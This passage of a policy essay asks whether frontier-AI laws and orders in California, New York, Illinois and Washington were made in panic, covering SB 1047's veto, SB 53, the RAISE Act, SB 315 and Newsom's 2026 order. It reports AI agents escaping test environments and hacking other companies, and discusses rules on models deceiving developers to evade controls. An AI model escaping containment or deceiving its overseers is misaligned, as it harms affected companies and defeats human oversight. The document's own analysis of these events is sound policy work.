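| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |

The legislature followed all its usual steps. The bill took 204 days from introduction to the final vote, which is normal for California, and Wiener had already published an outline, SB 294, in September 2023. The last amendments came on 22 August, six days before the Assembly voted, and the state constitution requires only three. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

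Opposition in the Senate grew even as the bill became milder, from one vote against it in May to nine in August. Doubters became louder, whereas Kuran and Sunstein would expect them to fall silent as alarm spreads. The early votes are less reassuring, because a bill this contentious probably should not have passed the Senate by 32 to 1. Many senators may not have looked at it closely until the industry complained, which would be inattention rather than panic.

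### A bill without an accident

The closest thing to a trigger was a series of warnings from AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, and two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted both in its analysis. The final vote came fifteen months after the second warning, whereas the Dangerous Dogs Act took eleven weeks in total.

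California's legislature had also taken up AI risk before most people were worried about it. In 2018 it passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference of AI researchers and others. The principles call AI's risks potentially "catastrophic or existential", but the resolution imposed no duties. ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 very likely explain why legislators moved from endorsing principles to writing rules.

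The official record contains some alarm. The Assembly committee's analysis begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of possible human extinction, and it repeats the phrase a page later to praise the bill. But the same analysis then spends several pages on loopholes, unclear definitions and numbers that might be wrong, so any alarm did not prevent scrutiny of the bill's text.

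### The evidence legislators had

Wiener's technical argument for the threshold was that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it. The largest models had used about 10^25 operations, and safety tests on them had found some warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Wiener therefore thought it prudent to test models trained with ten times as much computation before releasing them. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a non-profit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR thought developers now needed to check that more capable systems could not copy themselves or cause a catastrophe, because it was "no longer obvious" that they couldn't.

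This is a reasonable case for testing, but a much weaker case that any particular model will be dangerous. The Assembly committee itself thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations might be completely harmless.

The committee also found a flaw in the fine-tuning threshold, though its careful reasoning relied on poor data. According to leaked specifications posted on Twitter, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million, could start to change a model's behaviour. Yet the bill left the original developer responsible for altered copies until someone had added nearly a third as much computation as the threshold for a new model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety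 over such a range, so it let the regulator revise the numbers from 2027.

There was less evidence about the remedy. In July 2023 seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told the US Senate that his company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4. These statements showed that the duties were feasible, since the leading companies claimed to be doing much the same already, but nobody could show that such testing prevents catastrophes.

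The evidence was also more repetitive than it looked. The line about extinction appears three times in the Senate analysis, once in a letter from the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement and whose political arm was a sponsor of the bill. The Assembly committee then copied the Senate's account into its own analysis. A legislator who read everything would have kept meeting the same evidence, much as readers in the 1940s kept meeting J. Edgar Hoover's claim about sex crime. But the people who signed the statement included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures can't establish how large the danger is, but they show that the fear didn't start with an uninformed public.

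### Supporters and opponents

Two of the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth organisation Encode Justice, were worried about catastrophe. The third, Economic Security California Action, wrote mostly about competition. It wanted the rule on uniform prices because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled so much of the computing power that startups needed. That rule and the plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, are hard to explain as products of fear. Trade associations led the opposition, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also names the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li as a critic.

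Opponents' best argument concerned open models, which anybody can download and alter. A developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so the original shutdown rule might have made it impossible to release such models. Wiener tried to fix this in early June with an exception for certain licences, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes. The Chamber of Commerce found the new wording hard to interpret, and the Assembly committee replaced it with a simpler rule, under which developers need only be able to shut down what they control.

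That settled the shutdown question but not the liability one. The Chamber of Commerce wanted responsibility to rest with the user who intended harm, but the final bill still barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would materially enable a critical harm. A company can't take back a model once it's published, so a cautious one might have kept its most capable models closed. Supporters could fairly answer that a model should stay closed if strangers can easily turn it into a weapon. But the bill would have hindered open research, and the amendments reduced that effect without removing it.

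The worry about small developers was much weaker. More than 140 startups signed a letter against the bill, according to Keith Lindsey's student law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026). Wiener replied that startups would have "zero new duties" unless they spent over $100 million on training a model. Startups that built products on other companies' models still had a real interest, because they could have lost out if those companies stopped publishing the models, but this was the same objection as the open-model argument.

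The Chamber of Progress said the bill forced companies to write "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The Senate committee answered that this directly contradicted public statements by leading researchers and the companies' own executives. Those statements show that serious people believed in the threats, which is some evidence for them, but they are still forecasts. The dispute over how much evidence a legislature needs before acting on a severe but uncertain danger goes well beyond this bill.

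A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce also called the definition of a covered model both too broad and too narrow, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. Wiener first addressed this with the clause covering any model that performed similarly to one above the threshold. The Senate committee complained that nobody could tell which benchmarks would determine similarity. The clause was later removed, which Lindsey blames on political pressure. It would have covered efficient general models, but probably not a small model that was good at one dangerous task and poor at everything else.

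### Steamboats and red flags

Legislators who regulate a technology for the first time may write vague or badly aimed rules even if they aren't frightened. Lindsey argues that SB 1047 had several design flaws "common to early attempts to regulate transformative technologies" and compares it with laws on steamboats, food and road vehicles.

In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Ten weeks later Congress passed a law requiring inspections. The law did not define a safe boiler and left local judges to appoint the inspectors, who applied very different standards. In July 1852 at least seventy people died in the wreck of the *Henry Clay* near New York. Congress passed a new law 33 days later, which specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. Lindsey thinks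 it undoubtedly made steamboats safer. But enforcement was still local and sometimes corrupt, and in 1865 more than 1,700 people died when the overloaded *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi. In 1871 Congress set up a national inspection service.

Lindsey says of the 1838 Act that legislation "designed for speed" may not work as well as people hope. Yet the 1852 Act passed in less than half the time and was the better law. Congress can hardly have devised its technical rules in 33 days, so much of the text was probably ready before the wreck, as with the 1938 drug law. Congress also had fourteen years of experience with the failed 1838 Act.

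Lindsey compares the 1838 Act's vagueness with SB 1047's leaving details to a state agency. The comparison is fair, although the bill did contain exact thresholds and deadlines. A better comparison is with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required honest labels but did not require makers to show that a drug was safe or effective. Lindsey thinks SB 1047 made the same error by defining dangerous models by what went into them rather than by what they could do. But the bill used computation only to decide which models a developer had to test, and the tests concerned what the models could do.

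The comparison with Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865 is less convincing. That law limited steam vehicles to two miles an hour in towns and made someone walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had traction engines of up to fourteen tons in mind, but the rules also applied to the one-ton motor cars of the 1890s until Parliament relaxed them in 1896. SB 1047, by contrast, let an agency update its main threshold every year and restricted how people used a model only if an unreasonable risk remained. Lindsey reports the common view that the Act cost Britain its lead in making cars, but does not try to prove it.

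All these laws responded to visible harm or, in the case of meat and medicines, to exposed fraud and filth, while SB 1047 responded to predictions. The comparison is still useful because it shows that some signs of panic can have an innocent explanation. When a technology is new, evidence is nearly always thin and definitions clumsy.

### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) made complaints that match three of the five marks and one that matches none. He did not accuse the legislature of haste.

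His main complaint was that the bill judged a model's danger by its size. "Smaller, specialized models" might prove just as dangerous as large ones, he wrote, so a law about large ones could give the public "a false sense of security". Covering too little is the opposite of overbreadth and is not on the list of marks. The complaint about false security is close to symbolism, and Jessup and Miller made the same criticism of AMBER Alerts.

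Later events partly supported Newsom. Lindsey cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, or 3% of the bill's threshold, yet it scored higher on a reasoning test than leading models from a few months earlier. Falling prices would have widened this gap in coverage. Lindsey quotes a projection that the cost of training with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. The bill would then no longer have covered a model of that size, because the agency had no power to lower the $100 million minimum. But the bill was incomplete rather than symbolic, because companies at the frontier were likely to keep spending more than that on their newest models, so its audits and large fines would still have applied to the systems that were first to gain any new ability.

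Newsom's weakest objection was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The bill's duties applied to developing and releasing a model, and a general model that drafts shopping lists may also be able to help with a cyberattack. Any rule that requires testing before release will cover some harmless products, because nobody knows which ones are harmless until they are tested. The 1938 drug law covered every new drug for the same reason.

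The most serious charge against the bill is that it rested on thin evidence. Newsom objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Each was partly right. The Senate committee had cited a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that projected how much computation future models would use and what it would cost. But legislators had no comparable analysis of dangerous abilities, the bill's subject.

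Early revision can't apply to a bill that never took effect.

Wiener also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, but a badly aimed law can do both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a stronger objection to the veto in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. Mowshowitz pointed out that the bill would mainly have required companies that spent $100 million on a model to adopt, publish and follow a safety protocol.

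The veto message is therefore poor evidence that fear of AI was the problem. Newsom rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He also thought a California-only law might well be justified, which fits poorly with Lindsey's description of the veto as stressing the need for federal coordination. Newsom then recruited Li and other experts to study frontier models, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener.

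### Did lobbying decide it?

Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the "power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". There is some circumstantial evidence for this. Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His point about small models had appeared months earlier in the letter from the Chamber of Commerce's coalition, and the Chamber thanked him for the veto (CalChamber, 2024). Wiener said the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, which would be odd if Newsom mainly wanted better drafting.

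Lobbying probably mattered, if only because Newsom used the industry's arguments, but nobody has shown that it was decisive. Olle's group had just lost, and losing sides often blame money. Li and other academics had also made arguments similar to the industry's, and Newsom may have agreed with the industry because he found its case persuasive.

Newsom's veto is weak evidence that SB 1047 was a panic bill stopped by a calm governor, because he vetoed roughly one in six of the bills that reached him in 2024, including plenty that nobody would connect with fear. The veto is better evidence about the strength of public pressure. Wiener's office claimed that polls had repeatedly found overwhelming support for SB 1047 in both parties. If so, Newsom could reject a popular safety bill without much apparent fear of being blamed for the next disaster. Kenneth Baker did not have that freedom in 1991,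 when a badly injured child was in the news.

The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with two thirds of each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate were more than enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short, and legislators let the veto stand. Proof of lobbying would not settle whether the bill was good. Medicine makers fought Senator Copeland's food and drug bill for five years, and most people now think they were wrong.

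## Do the frontier-AI laws since enacted in California, New York and Illinois fit the pattern?

The frontier-AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted since the SB 1047 veto do not fit the pattern of panic lawmaking well. They put most of their duties on a few very large companies, and much of what they require is close to what those companies already did. Illinois did move quickly, passing its law sixteen days after the text first appeared in the bill. But the strongest criticism is that the laws are symbolic, because they mainly require companies to write, publish and follow safety plans.

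### The report that followed the veto

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of AI researchers and policy experts what California should do instead. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and the final report that June. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, but in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) he described the group's work as "empirical, science-based analysis" of what frontier models can do and the risks they pose.

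The experts recommended "trust but verify", an approach that Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in detail in a Carnegie Endowment report of the same name. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own ways of managing risk but makes them disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues think this eases the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on a fast-moving risk before the evidence is in and waiting until it may be too late. A modest first law produces evidence that legislators can use to write the next one.

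Some of the Carnegie report's contributors have a stake in the answer. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California report, now works for Anthropic, and another contributor has joined the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. People tend to think well of policies they helped design, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Senator Wiener acted on the experts' report within weeks. His new bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a smaller measure on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, he added transparency requirements for frontier companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group, lists the law's main parts as published risk assessments and safety disclosures, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers.

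### What the three laws require

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and they enacted the new text in 2026 as S.8828. Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

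| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | See next column | December 2025, with the new text enacted in 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent at least $100 million on training | As in California | As in California |
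| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | 100 people, or $1 billion | As in California | As in California |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model | Publish a safety protocol; install safeguards; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| Outside audits | None | Reportedly required | None | Every year from 2028 |
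| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fines | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits a year later |

Accounts of New York's RAISE Act differ on its audit duty and thresholds. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) says negotiators "quietly stripped" an audit duty from the act. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the act still requires a single audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) finds no audit duty in New York's or California's law. The table follows Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that had separately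 analysed New York's amended text. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York a threshold of 100 people and $100 million in computing costs, but those figures match the June bill.

### Sixteen days in Illinois

New York's legislature passed its bill in about three months, and negotiations with the governor took six more. California's legislature approved SB 53 about nine weeks after Wiener added the transparency rules. The Senate had passed the narrower bill before he added them, so the Assembly's committees did most of the scrutiny. Nine weeks is short, but legislators had spent most of 2024 arguing about a tougher version of the same idea, and the experts had then studied it for months.

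Illinois's SB 315 started in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and it had been idle for a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen took it over. *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly) replaced everything in it with the frontier-AI text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the legislature's actions on the bill.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Vote |
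|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Edly-Allen files the frontier-AI text | |
| 13 May | Senate Executive Committee backs it | 13–0 |
| 20 May | The committee backs a second amendment | 13–0 |
| 21 May | Senate adopts four amendments, one filed that day, and passes the bill | 52–5 |
| 25 May | House waives its rule on advance notice of hearings | 66–29 |
| 26 May | House Executive Committee backs the bill | 12–0 |
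| 27 May | House passes it without changes | 110–0 |

On these dates alone, SB 315 looks hasty, but its speed may partly reflect how Illinois normally legislates. The bill went from new text to final passage in a fraction of the time Britain spent on the Dangerous Dogs Act, and the House waived a safeguard meant to give people time to prepare. But the session ends on 31 May, and Illinois legislators routinely put new text into an old bill that has already cleared some early stages.

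The proposal also predated the amendment. FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026) records that Edly-Allen filed a bill with the same title, SB 3312, on 3 February. The bill went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media, and Dougherty reports that OpenAI told the committee in April that it was open to states coordinating their laws. Illinois took sixteen weeks from the February filing, an ordinary pace for a state legislature.

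The February date also helps to rule out the most obvious trigger, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at hacking that the company said it could not release it to the public. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterwards. Mythos came up repeatedly in the arguments for SB 315 and may have won it votes, but Edly-Allen had proposed legislation two months before the announcement.

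Illinois's main addition, the annual audit, wasn't a new idea either. An earlier AEI critique shows that New York's RAISE Act included regular outside audits while still in committee.

### Why did nobody in the House vote no?

A vote of 110 to 0 on a contested subject is somewhat suspicious. Kuran and Sunstein would expect people with doubts to keep quiet as alarm spreads, which could produce a vote like this.

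In Illinois, though, doubters spoke up and the sponsors changed the bill in response, which suggests that legislators weren't afraid to question it. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Capitol News Illinois, 2026) reports that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained on 13 May that nothing in the text would stop "my next-door neighbor" from working as an auditor. Within about a week, amendments set out who could do the audits, what they had to cover and how auditors should protect trade secrets, and moved the main deadline from 2027 to 2028. Curran signed on as a chief co-sponsor on 27 May, according to LegiScan.

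The trade groups stayed opposed. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard. The NYU center also lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Five Republican senators voted against the bill.

Support from the most prominent companies the law would regulate better explains the lopsided votes. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour. Capitol News Illinois reports that legislators were trying, "at the urging of industry lobbyists", to create a national standard by having several states pass matching laws. Legislators estimated that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market. A bill backed by the regulated companies, safety campaigners and both parties' leaders does not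 need fear to get 110 votes. The companies' support does raise the question of whether the bill required much of them.

A third possibility is that Illinois legislators felt safe copying a text that other states had tested. Two legislatures and two governors had approved the wording, so Illinois legislators could be confident that SB 53 was politically acceptable. But they had little way of knowing whether the law worked, because California's had been in force for less than five months and New York's had not yet taken effect. By contrast, Ontario had fourteen years of enforcement to look at when it borrowed Winnipeg's definition of a pit bull.

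### What legislators knew

The evidence of danger had grown stronger since SB 1047. Scott Wisor, policy director at the campaign group Secure AI, told Illinois legislators that three leading companies had found in their own evaluations that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. A company may gain from sounding powerful, but admitting such a danger also gives legislators a reason to regulate it.

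AEI had argued against the RAISE Act that the real danger is access to the materials for such weapons, not the AI. Materials are an obstacle, but if a weapon needs both materials and expertise, making the expertise easy to get still raises the risk. These laws require companies to assess, among other things, the size of that increase.

Daniel Didech, the sponsor in the Illinois House, went further and said the harms were no longer theoretical. According to Dougherty, he cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI in an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility. Neither is clearly the kind of event SB 315 defines. A shooting by someone who had talked to a chatbot is a different problem from a model that escapes control or helps build a nerve agent. Critics of panic laws rightly object when legislators use one danger to justify a law about another.

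Some of the language was alarmed too. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen compared AI to the "Wild Wild West" and spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", though her bill was much milder than her language.

Supporters in New York relied on a more ordinary argument, one that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction or on any particular estimate of the danger. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state Assembly, argued that companies had broken voluntary commitments because each feared losing ground to rivals that skipped safety steps. He argued that a legal minimum would remove that disadvantage, and said New York had already set one for cybersecurity.

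*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Legislators therefore had good evidence that companies could comply but, as with SB 1047, almost none that compliance would prevent a disaster.

### The $500 million line

Overbreadth is the easiest mark of panic-driven lawmaking to rule out. A developer faces the full set of duties only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. A startup that builds a legal chatbot on another company's model falls far below both thresholds.

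The audit requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would therefore exempt the firms with few or no lawyers for which Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, told Illinois senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement." Kudon's better point was that $500 million will come to look small as AI companies grow, and that firms that adapt large open models may meet the definition of a frontier developer. The revenue line could therefore become too low, much as compute thresholds do, though a company with $500 million in revenue can afford an auditor.

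The more serious worry is that the laws cover too little. A company's revenue indicates whether it can pay for compliance, but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train one of the most capable models and avoid most of the duties.

SB 53 also kept the 10^26 threshold from SB 1047. Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it ignored smaller models. That objection applies to SB 53 too, but he signed it. Presumably the omission mattered less to him once the duties were lighter, or it had never been his main reason for the veto.

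### Publishing a plan and following it

The case for calling these laws symbolic is fairly strong, because a company writes its own framework, decides which risks would be unacceptable, and then has to do what it wrote. Wisor, who helped shape the Illinois bill, said a company could promise to do four things, do all four and get an auditor to confirm it, and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world".

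The RAISE Act as passed would have gone further. According to Lawfare, its second main duty required companies to put in place "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, whatever their own plans said. The rewrite removed that duty. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened California's SB 53 as well.

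The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.6%. The leading laboratories earn many times more than $500 million, so the threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit probably matters more to them than the fine.

But these laws do give a company's published plan legal force. When these commitments were voluntary, a company could drop one whenever it liked. It must now publish and explain the change, and the attorney general can sue it for not following its plan.

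This gives companies a reason to promise less. If a firm can be fined for breaking a specific commitment, its lawyers will prefer a vague one. The NYU center quotes a typical example, "we may also solicit external expert input", which is so vague that no auditor could find a company had broken it. The center proposes that states set standards for what counts as an adequate framework; without them, audits could lead companies to write vaguer frameworks.

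A second problem with Illinois's audits is that SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which barely exist for frontier AI. The NYU center thinks the trade groups' complaint about this is weak, because audits don't begin until 2028 and the requirement itself will encourage people to develop methods. That may well happen, but the EU also set a start date for its high-risk rules in the hope that technical standards would be ready, and it had to postpone the rules. If Illinois also postpones its audits, the delay would count as early revision caused by poor planning.

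### Did SB 53 produce evidence?

Singer and colleagues respond to the charge that SB 53 is symbolic by arguing that a law that forbids little can still be worth having if it generates information. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state and disclose how they assess catastrophic risks, which is meant to leave later legislators better informed.

The first year was a hard test of this idea because it brought several incidents that a state would want to hear about. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious containment failures of their own within a few weeks.

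Yet SB 53 probably didn't require companies to report most of them. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is physically injured, and the attacks damaged computer systems but aren't known to have injured anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but with exceptions for testing and only where the deception clearly adds to catastrophic risk. Newsom seems to have noticed the gap, because in September he asked officials how to widen the definition to include the "recently reported incidents".

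So the evidence only partly supports the best defence of SB 53. The public learned about these failures, but largely because companies announced them. Felix Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also complains that developers' own risk reports underestimate threats and leave out important information. If that is right, California has so far relied on what developers report more than it has checked it. But a narrow reporting rule is easy to fix once a real incident shows where it fails, and nobody would have known in 2025 which incidents to list.

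### New York cut its law and California added to its own

New York's amendments look like the early revision that critics associate with panic laws. Negotiators cut the maximum fines by 90%, removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, and replaced the $100 million training-cost threshold with the $500 million revenue threshold. But they also widened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the number of casualties required from 100 to 50, and they kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

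These changes aren't evidence that New York regretted the law once people had calmed down, because the governor and the legislature agreed on them before it took effect. One plausible reason for the changes is "heavy industry influence", which the NYU center blames. Another is that they brought New York into line with California, which companies wanted. This fits fairly well with John Coffee's account of financial reform, in which industry weakens a law once public attention has moved on, except that in New York the weakening came before the signed law took effect in practice.

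In September 2026, by contrast, Newsom signed two California laws on auditing that don't require developers to be audited. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify "independent verification organizations" that check AI systems for danger. Moses explains that companies can choose whether to use them, and that if somebody later sues, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to join a state register and meet standards of independence.

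Both bills dated from early 2025, well over a year before the summer's hacks. So the hacks didn't inspire the bills, though they may have made them easier to sign.

### Order N-9-26

Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 is the closest thing to a panic measure in this group. He attributed it in the preamble to apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and to agents that had defeated their security controls and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes growing public alarm, made worse when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans". Several industry leaders had just backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development.

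The order brought forward work on the two audit laws. It also gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, including auditors based inside AI laboratories, independent checks of companies' frameworks, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement. In 1991, the British government similarly took up controls on dogs that it had voted down the year before.

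A politician who changes his mind after a frightening event may be panicking or may have learned something. In 2024, legislators had no example of a frontier model breaking out of its test environment and attacking a real company, but by September 2026 they had several. Kuang also notes that Newsom is likely to run for president in 2028, and attacking Washington's inaction on AI suits that campaign. New evidence and ambition explain the order without panic, although the alarm surely affected its timing.

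The order also did little beyond giving officials questions to answer and deadlines to meet. It directed them to examine whether each idea was technically feasible and likely to work, a step that panicked governments tend to skip.

Newsom's office named four expert advisers on 23 September and published the recommendations eight weeks later, whereas the earlier group had taken most of a year. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations, under which California would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. State officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

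According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days. The state would license auditors and might also assign them to companies, because a firm that picks and pays its own auditor has some influence over it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

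Most of these ideas have a long history. Legislators had already examined independent audits and the ability to shut a model down when they debated SB 1047. Giving the state power to order a shutdown goes further than SB 1047, under which the developer controlled the shutdown and the attorney general had to go to court.

The newest proposal is a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. It wasn't among the topics Newsom listed in September, so it must have been added in the following two months. Officials would have to define self-improvement, and because engineers at every leading laboratory already use AI to write code, a badly drawn cap could restrict a lot of ordinary programming. It would be sensible to start with the companion recommendation that companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI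 development.

All of this is still advice. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. If they also write the cap into a bill, the drafting of that clause and the evidence for it will need the most checking.

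## Were the presidential orders on AI made in panic?

Panic had little to do with the executive orders on AI that Presidents Biden and Trump signed. Biden's order of October 2023 built on a year of published work, and Trump's order of June 2026 made only voluntary requests of AI companies. Panic better explains a letter that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, at Trump's direction, which led the company to switch off its two most capable models that night. Officials sent the letter about a day after hearing of a weakness in one model's safeguards, and it covered far more people than the danger they named.

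### Why orders need a different test

An order's quick signing or later revocation is weak evidence of panic, because a president can sign an order without a hearing and a successor can cancel it. Biden revoked dozens of Trump's orders after taking office in 2021, and Trump revoked dozens of Biden's in 2025.

But presidential orders normally follow a procedure that a panicked White House might skip. Under rules from 1962, the Office of Management and Budget circulates a draft to the agencies it affects, and the Justice Department checks whether it is lawful. It is therefore more useful to ask whether officials had worked on the idea before the scare, whether other agencies saw the draft, which law the president relied on, and whether outsiders could read the reasons for the order.

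### Biden's order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but some of the groundwork was older than the chatbot. The law firm Covington lists the earlier steps in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). They include the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022, and the voluntary promises it obtained from AI companies in the summer of 2023.

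Biden did want his staff to hurry. Fortune (2023) reports that he told them they could not move at "a normal government pace", and that he spent an evening at Camp David watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Like the story of *WarGames* and Congress, this anecdote is poor evidence of panic. The film opened in July 2023, the same month the companies made their promises, so the White House was already at work. Reed's remark also doesn't show who drafted the order or why they chose its terms.

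The order mainly required private companies to report information to the government, and they did not need permission to build or release anything. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report the training, the steps taken to protect the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. Models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, had a lower threshold of 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

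These numbers had no better scientific basis than the EU's. But the order treated them as stopgaps until the Commerce Department wrote better definitions, and no published estimate put any existing model above 10^26 at the time. The order also commissioned research on questions its drafters could not answer, including whether to restrict open models. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. Frightened officials don't usually ask whether restrictions are justified and then accept that the evidence doesn't yet support them.

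Its legal basis was more open to criticism. Texas Public Radio (2023) explains that the power to make companies report came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that presidents have mostly used to secure supplies. In a letter to Congress, *House Document 118-75* (2023), Biden also invoked emergency economic powers to support a plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. He tied those powers to a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Neither law was written with AI in mind, but Congress had passed nothing newer, and presidents of both parties stretch old statutes in calm times too.

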